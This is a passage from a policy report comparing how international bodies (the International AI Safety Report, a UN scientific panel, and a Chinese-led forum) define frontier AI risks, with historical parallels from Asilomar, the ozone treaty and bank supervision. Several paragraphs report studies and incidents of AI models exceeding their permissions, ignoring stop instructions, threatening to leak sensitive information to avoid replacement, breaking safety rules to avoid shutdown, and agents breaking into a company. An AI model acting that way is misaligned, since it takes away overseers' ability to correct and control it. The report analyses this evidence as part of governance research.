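The *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned, is the closest of these to the early definition. A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 governments and international organisations, including the governments of Brazil, China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated experts to advise the writers. These experts could comment on a draft, but the writers decided which comments to use, and Yoshua Bengio, the chair, is ultimately responsible for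 the text. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. The report lists 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The civil society reviewers were mostly think tanks and research institutes, and none was a trade union.

The UN General Assembly created a broader body in 2025. Its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, come from 37 countries; eight of them are African, and no country has more than two. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. It published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel is broader by nationality than by occupation, since the report's web page describes the members as independent scientists and experts.

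A third list comes from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led forum. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) drew on contributors from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax, and from Africa, Europe and Latin America. Zeng Yi, who heads the work in Beijing, led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who commented on the origins of "frontier AI". The project was less evenly international than its joint leadership makes it look, because all 11 members of the writing group work for Chinese institutions or for the conference itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh was not part of that group.

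The same pair had led an earlier report for the conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025). Because the two reports share the same leaders and most of the same institutions, they count as one group's opinion rather than as agreement between two separate groups.

### What the lists have in common

| Risk | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | World Internet Conference, November 2026 |
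|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | One of eight main risks | Discussed | Discussed |
| Cyberattack | One of eight main risks | Discussed under AI agents | Discussed under misuse and crime |
| Loss of control | One of eight main risks | Discussed under AI agents | Discussed under catastrophic risks |
| False or manipulative content | One of eight main risks | Main finding | One of five main areas |
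| Effects on jobs | One of eight main risks | Discussed | Discussed under social risks |
| Concentrated computing power | Not a main risk | Main finding | Discussed as a weakness in supply |
| Dependence on foreign AI | Not a main risk | Main finding | Not a main area |
| Neglected languages and cultures | Not a main risk | Main finding | Not a main area |
| Harm to children | Not a main risk | Main finding | Discussed mainly through education |
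| Discrimination and privacy | Left to other bodies | Main finding | Not a main area |

Misuse and loss of control appear in every column. The groups differ more on how far loss of control has progressed. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, defining it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July, the United Nations panel wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of agents violating them was accumulating. In November, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh described the real-world evidence for catastrophic risk as limited, though they thought the consequences could be severe. They considered three other areas more pressing: crime and misuse, false information, and failures in critical services such as hospitals and banks.

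Much of the contrast between the first two columns comes from the groups' instructions, since the safety report's second edition deliberately left bias and privacy to other bodies. Bengio chaired both that edition and the broader first one, and he co-chairs the UN panel, which suggests that a group's instructions can matter as much as who leads it.

### What the UN panel added

The panel's largest addition is about who controls the technology. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. Single companies have at least 80 per cent of the world market at several points in the supply chain, including NVIDIA in chip design and TSMC in manufacturing the most advanced chips.

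Early documents on frontier risk treated the small number of developers mostly as a convenience for regulators, who would have only a few companies to supervise. The UN panel sees the small number as a danger. Companies decide privately which safeguards to build and when to release a model, and a country that relies on foreign models and data centres may lose practical control over how AI works in its own schools and hospitals. A supplier could also threaten to withdraw the service. Several of the panel's members live in countries with no frontier developer, so it is plausible that they pressed this point, but the published text does not record who proposed what.

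The panel also gave more attention to language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test models in only a small fraction of them. Over 1,000 languages now have enough digital material and social support for developers to include them properly, so part of the gap comes from a lack of investment rather than a technical limit.

The panel discussed children separately. It cited an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South had had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also described a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot, playing a romantic character, encouraged him to "come home". The boy's case does not fit the categories of misuse and loss of control very well, because the chatbot was doing roughly what a product designed to hold a user's attention does. Nobody was using it as a weapon, and it was not escaping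 its developer's control.

The co-chairs emphasised different parts of the report when it came out. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warned of deceptive AI and catastrophic harm, while Ressa said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". The report supports both messages. With only one of them as chair, the panel might have published much the same findings but presented them differently to the press.

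### How Chinese definitions differ

Chinese official texts have included loss of control for some time. The 2025 World Internet Conference report describes a series of such texts, beginning with the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, that are meant to balance development with safety and address the danger of losing control of the technology. The latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, sorts risks by whether they arise within the technology, from its use, or as a knock-on effect. It also has a separate framework for agents.

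The conference's definition of frontier AI is broader than the American one. It includes the best models in specialised fields, as well as agents and robots built on such models, and it sets no threshold for computing power. The drug-discovery system that Anderljung and colleagues excluded in 2023 could qualify, as could a model that falls just short of California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a definition is harder to evade but less predictable than a compute threshold.

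In 2025 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also treated export controls and "technological blockades" as obstacles to managing AI risk. Few American lists would include them. The Chinese government makes a very similar complaint about chip controls. Their inclusion is the clearest sign in these documents that where the authors work affected what they counted as a problem.

Nationality may also affect what authors leave out. The UN panel warned that AI had expanded governments' capacity to monitor whole populations, but the conference's 2026 definitions of its five risk areas don't mention state surveillance. Most of the early Western definitions didn't mention it either, so the omission isn't unique to China. Still, adding people to a group can make some subjects harder to raise, especially if the group needs approval from a government that conducts such surveillance.

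The conference's ranking of risks depends partly on counts of incidents, which deserve some caution. In 2025 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that recorded incidents had grown from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. A year later they used the same source, an OECD monitor of media reports, but gave a figure of about 2,700 for 2024. The two reports must have counted differently. They also warn in the later report that more reports of incidents do not prove that more incidents occurred. This is particularly important for fraud and deepfakes, which journalists can see more easily than a gradual loss of skills.

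### The same questions in 68 countries

A survey in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) comes closer to the ideal test, because everyone answered the same questions. In May 2024, UN staff asked 348 experts from 68 countries how worried they were that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The experts rated 14 kinds of harm from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). Half came from the UN's Western group, which covers Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and a few other countries. These are some of the average ratings:

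| Harm | Western group | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to reliable information | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Unequal control and ownership of AI | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Wrong answers in critical fields such as medicine | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 3.04 | 2.98 |
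| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | 2.95 | 3.28 |

Both halves of the sample put the same four harms at the top and the same two at the bottom. Experts outside the Western group worried more about loss of control than those in it, contrary to the common idea that it is a preoccupation of rich countries. But they still rated it second from last.

The experts differed more by sex than by region. The largest gap between the two regional groups was 0.35 points, for wrong answers in critical fields, while the gap between women and men reached 0.63 for violations of human rights. Men ranked malicious use by non-state groups third and discrimination sixth, and women ranked them the other way round. If these experts are typical, a drafting group of men from every continent could still set priorities close to those of 2023.

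The survey has limits. UN staff drew up the list of harms and found most of the experts through their own networks and referrals. The 18-month period also favoured familiar harms over ones that might take longer to develop. That period ended in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the incident does not prove the experts wrong.

Armed conflict ranked near the top of the concerns in both groups, with 75 per cent of all respondents concerned or very concerned. Yet it is not among the eight risks in the *International AI Safety Report*, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh deliberately left out military uses. The early definition also focused on weapons held by malicious users rather than armies. A wider choice of authors has changed little on this point, probably because governments prefer to discuss their own weapons elsewhere.

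All of these groups consist of experts. A citizens' panel would instead show what members of the public, usually chosen by lot, conclude after they have had time to question specialists. Ordinary surveys suggest that such a panel might start from different priorities. The British and American participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, for example, worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones. But survey respondents have not heard the arguments on both sides about each danger, and a panel could change its mind after hearing them. The choice of witnesses would also matter, because a panel that heard only from AI companies and safety institutes could arrive at the early definition again.

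### Why the lists agree

Agreement between rivals is some evidence that a danger is real. Chinese researchers who object to American export controls have little reason to repeat American companies' warnings without believing them. They also have some evidence of their own from Zeng's institute in Beijing, which tested models in simulated operating systems, databases and similar environments and found that some exceeded their permissions or ignored a human instruction to stop.

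But the groups were not independent. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, another senior adviser, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who led one of the report's chapters, also contributed to the World Internet Conference's work. Ó hÉigeartaigh had informally reviewed the safety report.

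Bengio and colleagues use "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting before the facts are clear and waiting until it may be too late. The UN panel adopted the same phrase for the same problem five months later. Because the two bodies share a chair, this is good evidence that ideas passed from one to the other. But the overlap is only three people on a panel of 40, and the other members didn't necessarily accept those ideas uncritically.

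The overlap in evidence is a bigger problem than the overlap in people. The UN panel noted that companies design most safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise took one of their main examples of dangerous behaviour from Anthropic, whose tests in fictional companies found that some models threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced. The UN panel also cited laboratory cases in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Because several international assessments rely on experiments of this kind, they should not be counted as separate confirmations, and they will all lose support if the experiments turn out to be misleading.

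The break-ins of July 2026 were a different kind of evidence because they affected real companies. They came too late to explain why the first two groups included loss of control, since the *International AI Safety Report* came out in February and the UN panel published on 1 July. They may have influenced the conference's November report, which cites them.

The case is therefore stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Experts in both halves of the UN survey rated malicious use highly before most of these reports existed, and police and security agencies record fraud and cyberattacks independently of AI developers. Loss of control has fewer independent sources. The Beijing tests and the break-ins make it hard to dismiss, but they support concern about agents disobeying instructions more directly than they support a forecast of catastrophe.

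### Do the additions change the remedies?

Neither the *International AI Safety Report* nor the UN panel recommends policies, because both were instructed to inform governments without advising them. Both do describe possible responses, and for the most dangerous models these are largely what governments and developers were already discussing in 2023: tests before release, outside checks, monitoring and incident reporting. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend much the same for severe and irreversible harms, and add limits set in advance and a way for people to take over or shut down a system. Even widely supported measures are often missing. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

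Some additions would change how these measures work. The UN panel supported Orembo's point about testing when it reported that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A model might therefore pass an English test for fraud and still help a criminal write convincing messages to users of a mobile-money service in East Africa. Testers would need people who speak the relevant languages and people who know how local payment systems work. This would improve the existing tests by addressing an issue that the early definition left out.

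For slow harms, such as effects on work and education, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose following different occupations and age groups over time, then adjusting training, teaching and help for people who change jobs. They cite an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. The students did better in practice, but after losing access they scored about 17 per cent lower in examinations than students who had never used it. Testing the model for dangerous knowledge would not have revealed this effect; a school would have to compare its students' results to find it.

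Because the UN panel is concerned about foreign control, it describes spending as well as rules, including regional safety institutes, computing power that countries could share, and a proposed Global Fund on AI. To protect rights, it points to impact assessments throughout a system's life, including some that specifically consider children. Governments already use such assessments for other purposes, so the main obstacle is deciding who must carry them out and what happens if the result is bad.

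The longer list creates a conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Suppose Uganda's health ministry wants software to help nurses decide which patients need a doctor first. It could rent a closed model from an American company. The company could watch for misuse, but it could also end the service, and patients' records might have to leave the country. With an open-weight model, the records could stay in Uganda and no supplier could take the software away. But criminals could download the same model and remove its safeguards, and its developer could do almost nothing to stop them.

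Restricting powerful open models looks prudent if misuse is the only danger considered, but if dependence also counts as a danger, the restriction harms countries that could otherwise run those models themselves. Chip controls raise a similar problem. Amodei wants to keep them for safety and security, while the Chinese-led group says such controls make cooperation on safety harder. The UN panel expects national security concerns to keep limiting access to the most powerful models, and suggests reducing the disadvantage to other countries through wider access to computing power and support for their languages. It does not say how capable a model would have to be before the danger of releasing it outweighed a country's interest in running its own.

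## What happened when small groups defined risks in other fields?

Countries that disagree about open models and chip exports could spend years looking for rules that suit them all. The club approach avoids that delay by letting a few like-minded countries go first. Small groups led this way on genetic engineering, the ozone layer and bank safety, and outsiders then tried, with varying success, to get a say.

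### The case for starting small

The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued for the club approach in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They noted that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want, and said this can be a rational choice. They claimed that large organisations that start small tend to become "deeper in a cooperative sense", meaning that their members commit to more.

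Suppose five states of equal size are negotiating a pollution rule that all of them must follow. On a scale where a higher number means a stricter rule, they want 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each votes for whichever proposal is closer to what it wants. If all five decide by simple majority, the result is 6. A proposal of 8 would lose to it by three votes to two, because the states that want 2, 4 and 6 all prefer 6. A proposal of 4 would lose by the same margin.

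If the three keenest states start alone, they set the rule at 8, the middle position among them. When the other two join later, a simple majority of the five would lower it to 6. But if the founders have agreed that any change needs a two-thirds majority, four of the five must vote for it. Only three prefer 6 to 8, so the rule stays at 8, and the latecomers are left with a stricter rule that they did not choose.

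The benefit depends on the latecomers joining. If each number is the amount of pollution a state cuts, three members at 8 and two outsiders at 2 and 4 cut 30 units in total, the same as five states at 6. The total rises to 40 only if the outsiders accept the founders' rule. A state that wants 2 has little reason to accept 8 unless membership brings something else, such as trade or money, or its own views have become stricter. The founder that wants 6 also has a reason to object, because it would get the rule it wants if all five states took part from the beginning.

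Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the argument for a small start holds only if every member must follow the same rule. He accepted that some agreements require this. Countries that share a currency, for example, have to share a money supply. But many treaties set different obligations for different members, and in his model of such treaties the trade-off between wide membership and deep cooperation disappears.

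In one of his examples, four states would each emit one unit of pollution if left alone, and a fifth, more reluctant state would emit two. One of the four willing states proposes the treaty. These are the approximate results:

| | Proposer emits | Each of the other three willing states emits | Reluctant state emits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty among the four willing states | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.5 |
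| Treaty among all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.2 |

The reluctant state cuts its pollution by only a third, but the wider treaty still achieves much more than the narrow one. Because the other states gain from that cut, the proposer can ask three of them to do more and still leave them better off than with no treaty.

The reluctant state would do even better by staying out, since it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that the whole treaty fails if any invited state refuses, and concedes that this assumption is a limitation. Real treaties usually take effect once a set number of states have ratified them.

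The danger from outsiders therefore depends on what the members are cooperating on. Countries that agree to lower tariffs can keep the lower rates for one another, but a country that cuts pollution cannot reserve the cleaner air for its partners. Starting with a small group is most likely to fail when outsiders can defeat its purpose, for example when factories that close in member countries reopen in outside ones.

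### Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Within two years other researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Participants at a 1973 conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of the inquiry.

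Berg chose a small group, and in July 1974 it asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The group also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

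Of the sources cited here, the fullest account of the meeting is by Donald Fredrickson, who later that year became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), he writes that Berg took suggestions but decided the final invitation list himself. About 90 Americans and 60 people from abroad attended, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. Nobody came from China or the Global South, as the historian Matthew Cobb points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025).

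The organisers defined the danger as an accident. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes the meeting's purpose as managing the risk that researchers might unintentionally create harmful pathogens. The remedy was containment, for which laboratories could use physical barriers. The biologist Sydney Brenner also promoted "biological containment", or working with organisms that could not survive if they escaped.

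On the last morning, participants received a statement that the organisers had written overnight. They quickly approved Brenner's summary: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." They then argued about details until lunch, when Berg called for a vote on the whole text. Only four or five people opposed it, among them James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed up to the original pause. The next day, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

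### What the biologists set aside

Biological weapons were not on the agenda, and writers disagree about why. Cobb says the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had apparently dealt with the subject. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) calls the treaty a pretext, and says the organisers feared an alarmist reaction, though they knew many participants were worried about weapons.

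The historian Susan Wright argues that the meeting's broader purpose was to support a decision the NIH had already made to develop voluntary controls. In her view, the organisers therefore had to exclude basic questions about future military, industrial and medical uses. Her comments appear in *Spineless again*, the newsletter of Biosafety Now, a campaign group to which she belongs, though she had also written a scholarly book on the period.

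Fredrickson's account suggests a less calculating motive. The participants had three and a half days to agree on highly technical rules, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, warned them that they had nobody else to turn to if they failed. A short agenda would have suited the organisers whether they wanted to protect their field or were just running out of time.

Ethics did come up. The speakers included lawyers connected with the Hastings Institute, which studied ethics and the life sciences, and one of them told the scientists that the risks and benefits of their work were social issues as well as scientific ones. But the participants voted on how to do the experiments safely, not on which uses of genetic engineering society should allow or who should decide.

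The campaign group Science for the People tried to raise the last of these questions. In an open letter to the meeting, it said that such decisions "must not be made without public participation" and asked for the pause to continue until the public had more say. The letter's signers were themselves geneticists and molecular biologists, including Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. Participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

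Berg had learned a few weeks earlier that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified. Cobb thinks if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

### What the narrow meeting cost

One drawback was probably excessive caution. When a panel presented its proposed safeguards, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they probably had too little experience. The resulting rules forced many researchers to use scarce high-security laboratories. In 1977 a meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, but the rules did not become substantially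 looser until the end of 1978.

Fredrickson warns against judging the participants by what scientists learned later. He says the panel had considered how unlikely such a change was, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb its report. More specialists in infectious disease might have helped, though they would have had the same three and a half days.

After the meeting, towns, states and Congress debated laws on laboratory research, and opponents went to court to stop the experiments. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recrimination and anxiety. He does not show that a wider meeting would have prevented this, and inviting the critics might only have started the argument sooner. But the lawyers at Asilomar had told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, so the reaction should not have surprised them.

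Asilomar is harder to blame for what happened with weapons. The Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb says members of its delegation were involved. (Fredrickson lists five Soviet participants, while the South Seattle Emerald reports three.) A government prepared to break a treaty it had signed would hardly have changed course because of a discussion among biologists in California. The discussion might have made Western scientists more alert to the possibility of weapons work, but that is a much smaller benefit.

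Outsiders did gain some influence when the revised American rules of 1978 brought more people from outside molecular biology onto the NIH committee and gave members of the public seats on the local committees that oversaw laboratories. Even so, Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is the approach to scientific self-regulation it established, rather than its specific rules, and that people still hold up this approach as a model.

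### The second attempt, fifty years later

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the organisers deliberately invited a wider range of people, including social scientists, policymakers, artists and 60 younger participants. People from China and the Global South attended, as did members of Indigenous groups who wanted control over the use of their regions' genetic resources. This time biological weapons were one of the main themes.

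The wider group agreed on much less. The organisers soon gave up on reaching a single position on each theme, and instead published any statement that at least 10 per cent of participants supported. They published 27 of these statements, which they called "entreaties". Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect roughly this result from a larger membership, but the 2025 meeting also covered far more subjects than the 1975 one, which would have made agreement difficult for any group.

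Inviting a varied group did not guarantee a full discussion of the risks either. Cobb, who attended, reports that participants did not debate the genetic modification of human embryos. They also said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although the organisers had raised the subject. Critics of gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, attended, but gene drives did not become a focus of argument.

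Cobb thinks people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, as the biologists largely did in 1975. He argues that large financial interests are already involved in AI, so governments can do little until the harm becomes overwhelming. But California enacted SB 53, though in a weakened form, less than three weeks after his essay appeared.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Atmospheric chemists had warned since 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The industrial countries made and used most CFCs and did most to shape the treaty. When it took effect in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption, according to Gilligan.

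India and China were not among them. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply but set up no fund to help them pay for substitutes. Without having to dispute the chemistry, the two governments argued that rich countries had caused almost all the damage and should pay to repair it.

They could also defeat the treaty's purpose. It originally required industrial countries to halve their consumption by the end of the century. If the members' 82 units had fallen to 41 while the outsiders' 18 units quadrupled to 72, the world would have used 113 units, more than the 100 it started with. The two countries could plausibly have caused that much growth, because they had over a third of the world's people, most of whom did not yet own a refrigerator.

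In London in 1990, the members agreed to create a fund of $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave them another reason to join. The delay lasted only a few years, but the factories that the two countries built around CFCs in the meantime would have to be converted later.

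Both sides of the theoretical argument can find support in this case. Gilligan cites the Protocol as a treaty whose founders did not worry that more members would weaken it. A supporter of the club approach could answer that the treaty began without the world's two most populous countries and expanded later, just as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend. But at the London meeting, members also strengthened the treaty, replacing the plan to halve CFC use with a plan to end it. They could add members and strengthen the treaty at the same time because poorer countries had a slower timetable and help with the costs, which supports Gilligan's point about different obligations.

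### Bank supervision

The Basel Committee first met in February 1975, the same month as the Asilomar conference. The central banks of a small group of rich countries had set it up after a German bank, Herstatt, collapsed and left banks abroad with losses. Its members, central bankers and bank supervisors, saw the danger mainly as the failure of a large international bank.

In 1988 the Basel Committee, on which Brazil had no seat, agreed that international banks should have capital, their own funds for absorbing losses, equal to at least 8 per cent of their loans and other assets, weighted by risk. The weights depended heavily on whether a borrower's country belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A bank needed no capital to lend $100 million to an OECD government, but it needed $8 million to lend the same sum in dollars to Brazil. This gave banks a reason to lend less to Brazil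 or charge it more.

Over a hundred countries eventually adopted the 1988 standard, though most had no part in writing it. Unlike India and China with the ozone treaty, they had little to gain by refusing, because their banks wanted to do business in the founders' markets and investors treated compliance as a sign of soundness. They were in a similar position to the latecomers in the five-state example.

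The Committee corrected that problem before it admitted the countries affected, by dropping the OECD distinction from its new rules in 2004. It added new members only after the financial crisis of 2008, which began in the founders' banking systems. The leaders of the G20, a group that includes the largest emerging economies, called for wider membership of the bodies that set financial standards. In 2009 the Committee grew from 13 jurisdictions to 27, adding Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa among others.

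The newcomers could then help negotiate the post-crisis rules, known as Basel III. These added requirements on ready cash and total borrowing but kept the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. This is plausibly a case of path dependence, since banks and supervisors had by then spent two decades building their systems around the ratio. The Committee also works by consensus, so the new members could not have removed the ratio without the founders' agreement.

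Outsiders waited more than twenty years for a seat, but it is difficult to say what harm the delay did. Supervisors from Brazil or India might have questioned the founders' confidence in their own banks before 2008, or they might equally have concentrated on how their own countries' debts were treated, as most governments would.

### What got outsiders in

India and China won better terms because the ozone treaty could fail without them. The countries that joined the Basel Committee in 2009 had large economies, and the founders wanted their cooperation in a crisis. The signatories of the Science for the People letter had no such leverage at Asilomar. People from outside molecular biology gained seats only after towns and legislators had threatened to impose their own restrictions on the research. Countries with little power have done less well, and most still have no seat on the Basel Committee.

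It was also easier to change the outcome when there was a lasting group to join. The ozone treaty's members met regularly and could change its terms, and the Basel Committee was a permanent body. But once the Asilomar conference ended, anyone who wanted a different outcome had to take the argument to the NIH, a city council or Congress.

The subject of the dispute also mattered. India, China and the founders of the ozone treaty disagreed mostly about who should pay, which they could settle with a fund and extra time. Asilomar's critics disagreed with its organisers about what the danger was and who had the right to decide. More money for laboratories would not have settled that disagreement, and inviting a much wider group in 2025 did not settle it either.

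## Did leaving parties out delay or distort joint safety work?

The harm from leaving countries out is even harder to judge for AI than for banking, because the record covers only three years, from the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to the autumn of 2026. Critics say the small group that began the work at Bletchley lost years of cooperation with China, drove other countries into a rival bloc and turned later summits against safety. Defenders reply that the group started useful work within months.

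### Telling delay from distortion

Exclusion delayed joint work only if the work could have started earlier with a party that was willing and able to take part but was kept out. The clearest evidence would be an offer that the founders turned down, followed by a gap and then joint work much like what the party had offered. A gap alone is weak evidence, because perhaps nobody wanted to start sooner.

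Joint safety work is distorted when it starts on time but focuses on the founders' problems. Suppose ten governments begin testing chatbots together, and one asks on the first day for tests of medical advice in Kiswahili. If the programme spends two years on weapons questions in English before anyone takes up the request, it has neglected that member's problem. Minutes, budgets and lists of tests would show this, though they might also show that the member agreed to wait because it thought weapons more urgent.

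A third kind of harm would be a backlash from people the founders left out, such as rival blocs and hostile summits. All these claims combine checkable dates with a guess about what governments would have done if the invitations had been different.

### The network of institutes

Britain's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three as technical government bodies that had no power to regulate and mainly tested advanced models. The British institute had about £100 million to spend until 2030 and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

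At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to work towards a network of such bodies. These were the same governments that had reached the testing agreement at Bletchley. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Only Kenya had not been part of the Bletchley testing agreement. The membership that British officials chose for one afternoon in 2023 therefore carried over almost unchanged into a permanent body. Path dependence would predict this, but one would also expect it if these were simply the governments most interested in testing.

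China was not a member, and in 2024 it had no obvious body to send. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in it, and the network had no website in Chinese. Chinese institutions launched a more substantial counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. But the lack of an institute can't fully explain China's absence, because Kenya joined without one.

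The members' joint tests covered more than the early definition might suggest. In a first trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes checked how one of Meta's Llama models handled general knowledge, invented facts and several languages. Singapore then led a larger exercise in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. A later exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

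These subjects are evidence against a strong claim of distortion. The joint exercises did not focus mainly on biological weapons or loss of control, and Kiswahili was on the list of test languages within months of Kenya joining. But the subjects did not include discrimination, and the network ran tests in Mandarin without China and in Telugu without India. Native speakers anywhere can judge whether an answer is dangerous, but those living abroad are less likely to know which frauds are current in Chengdu or Hyderabad.

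In 2025 the two largest institutes and then the network itself changed their names:

| Original name | New name | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Kept weapons and cyberattack, added a team on criminal misuse, and dropped bias and freedom of speech |
| AI Safety Institute (US) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Kept cyber, biological and chemical risks, and added the testing of foreign systems and opposition to burdensome foreign rules |
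| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 | Concentrated on methods of testing, with no mention of safety in the name |

The British change is the clearest case of distortion in this history. Fifteen months after the government promised that its institute would look at social harms such as bias, a new government dropped bias from the institute's work. The people who had raised such harms before Bletchley had no formal role in which to defend the promise. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts already thought in 2024 that the institutes were too specialised and worried that they would neglect fairness. The British institute's work became narrower still when it was renamed.

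Exclusion may still not have caused the change. Britain announced the new name three days after the Paris summit, where it had refused to sign a text it considered weak on national security. Donald Trump, who had little sympathy for work on bias, had just returned to office, and British ministers may have wanted to stay close to the United States, their main partner. A trade union on the institute's board would have made the change more embarrassing, but probably couldn't have stopped it.

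The new scope in Washington also changed China's place in the work. The American centre now had instructions to examine foreign models for security flaws and hostile influence, and that autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its testers had no Chinese counterparts with whom they could compare findings.

### Did China's absence cost years?

China's absence should have harmed joint safety work more than any other country's, because it has developers close to the frontier. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, describes models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as nearly as powerful as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign institutes can test the models after release. But the institutes lack access before release, when a developer can still fix a fault or keep a dangerous model from being downloaded.

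Incident reporting has a separate history, mostly in direct talks between Washington and Beijing. The two governments first met officially on AI in Geneva in May 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says this single round made no meaningful progress, and that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official safety talks stopped for about two years (The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026)).

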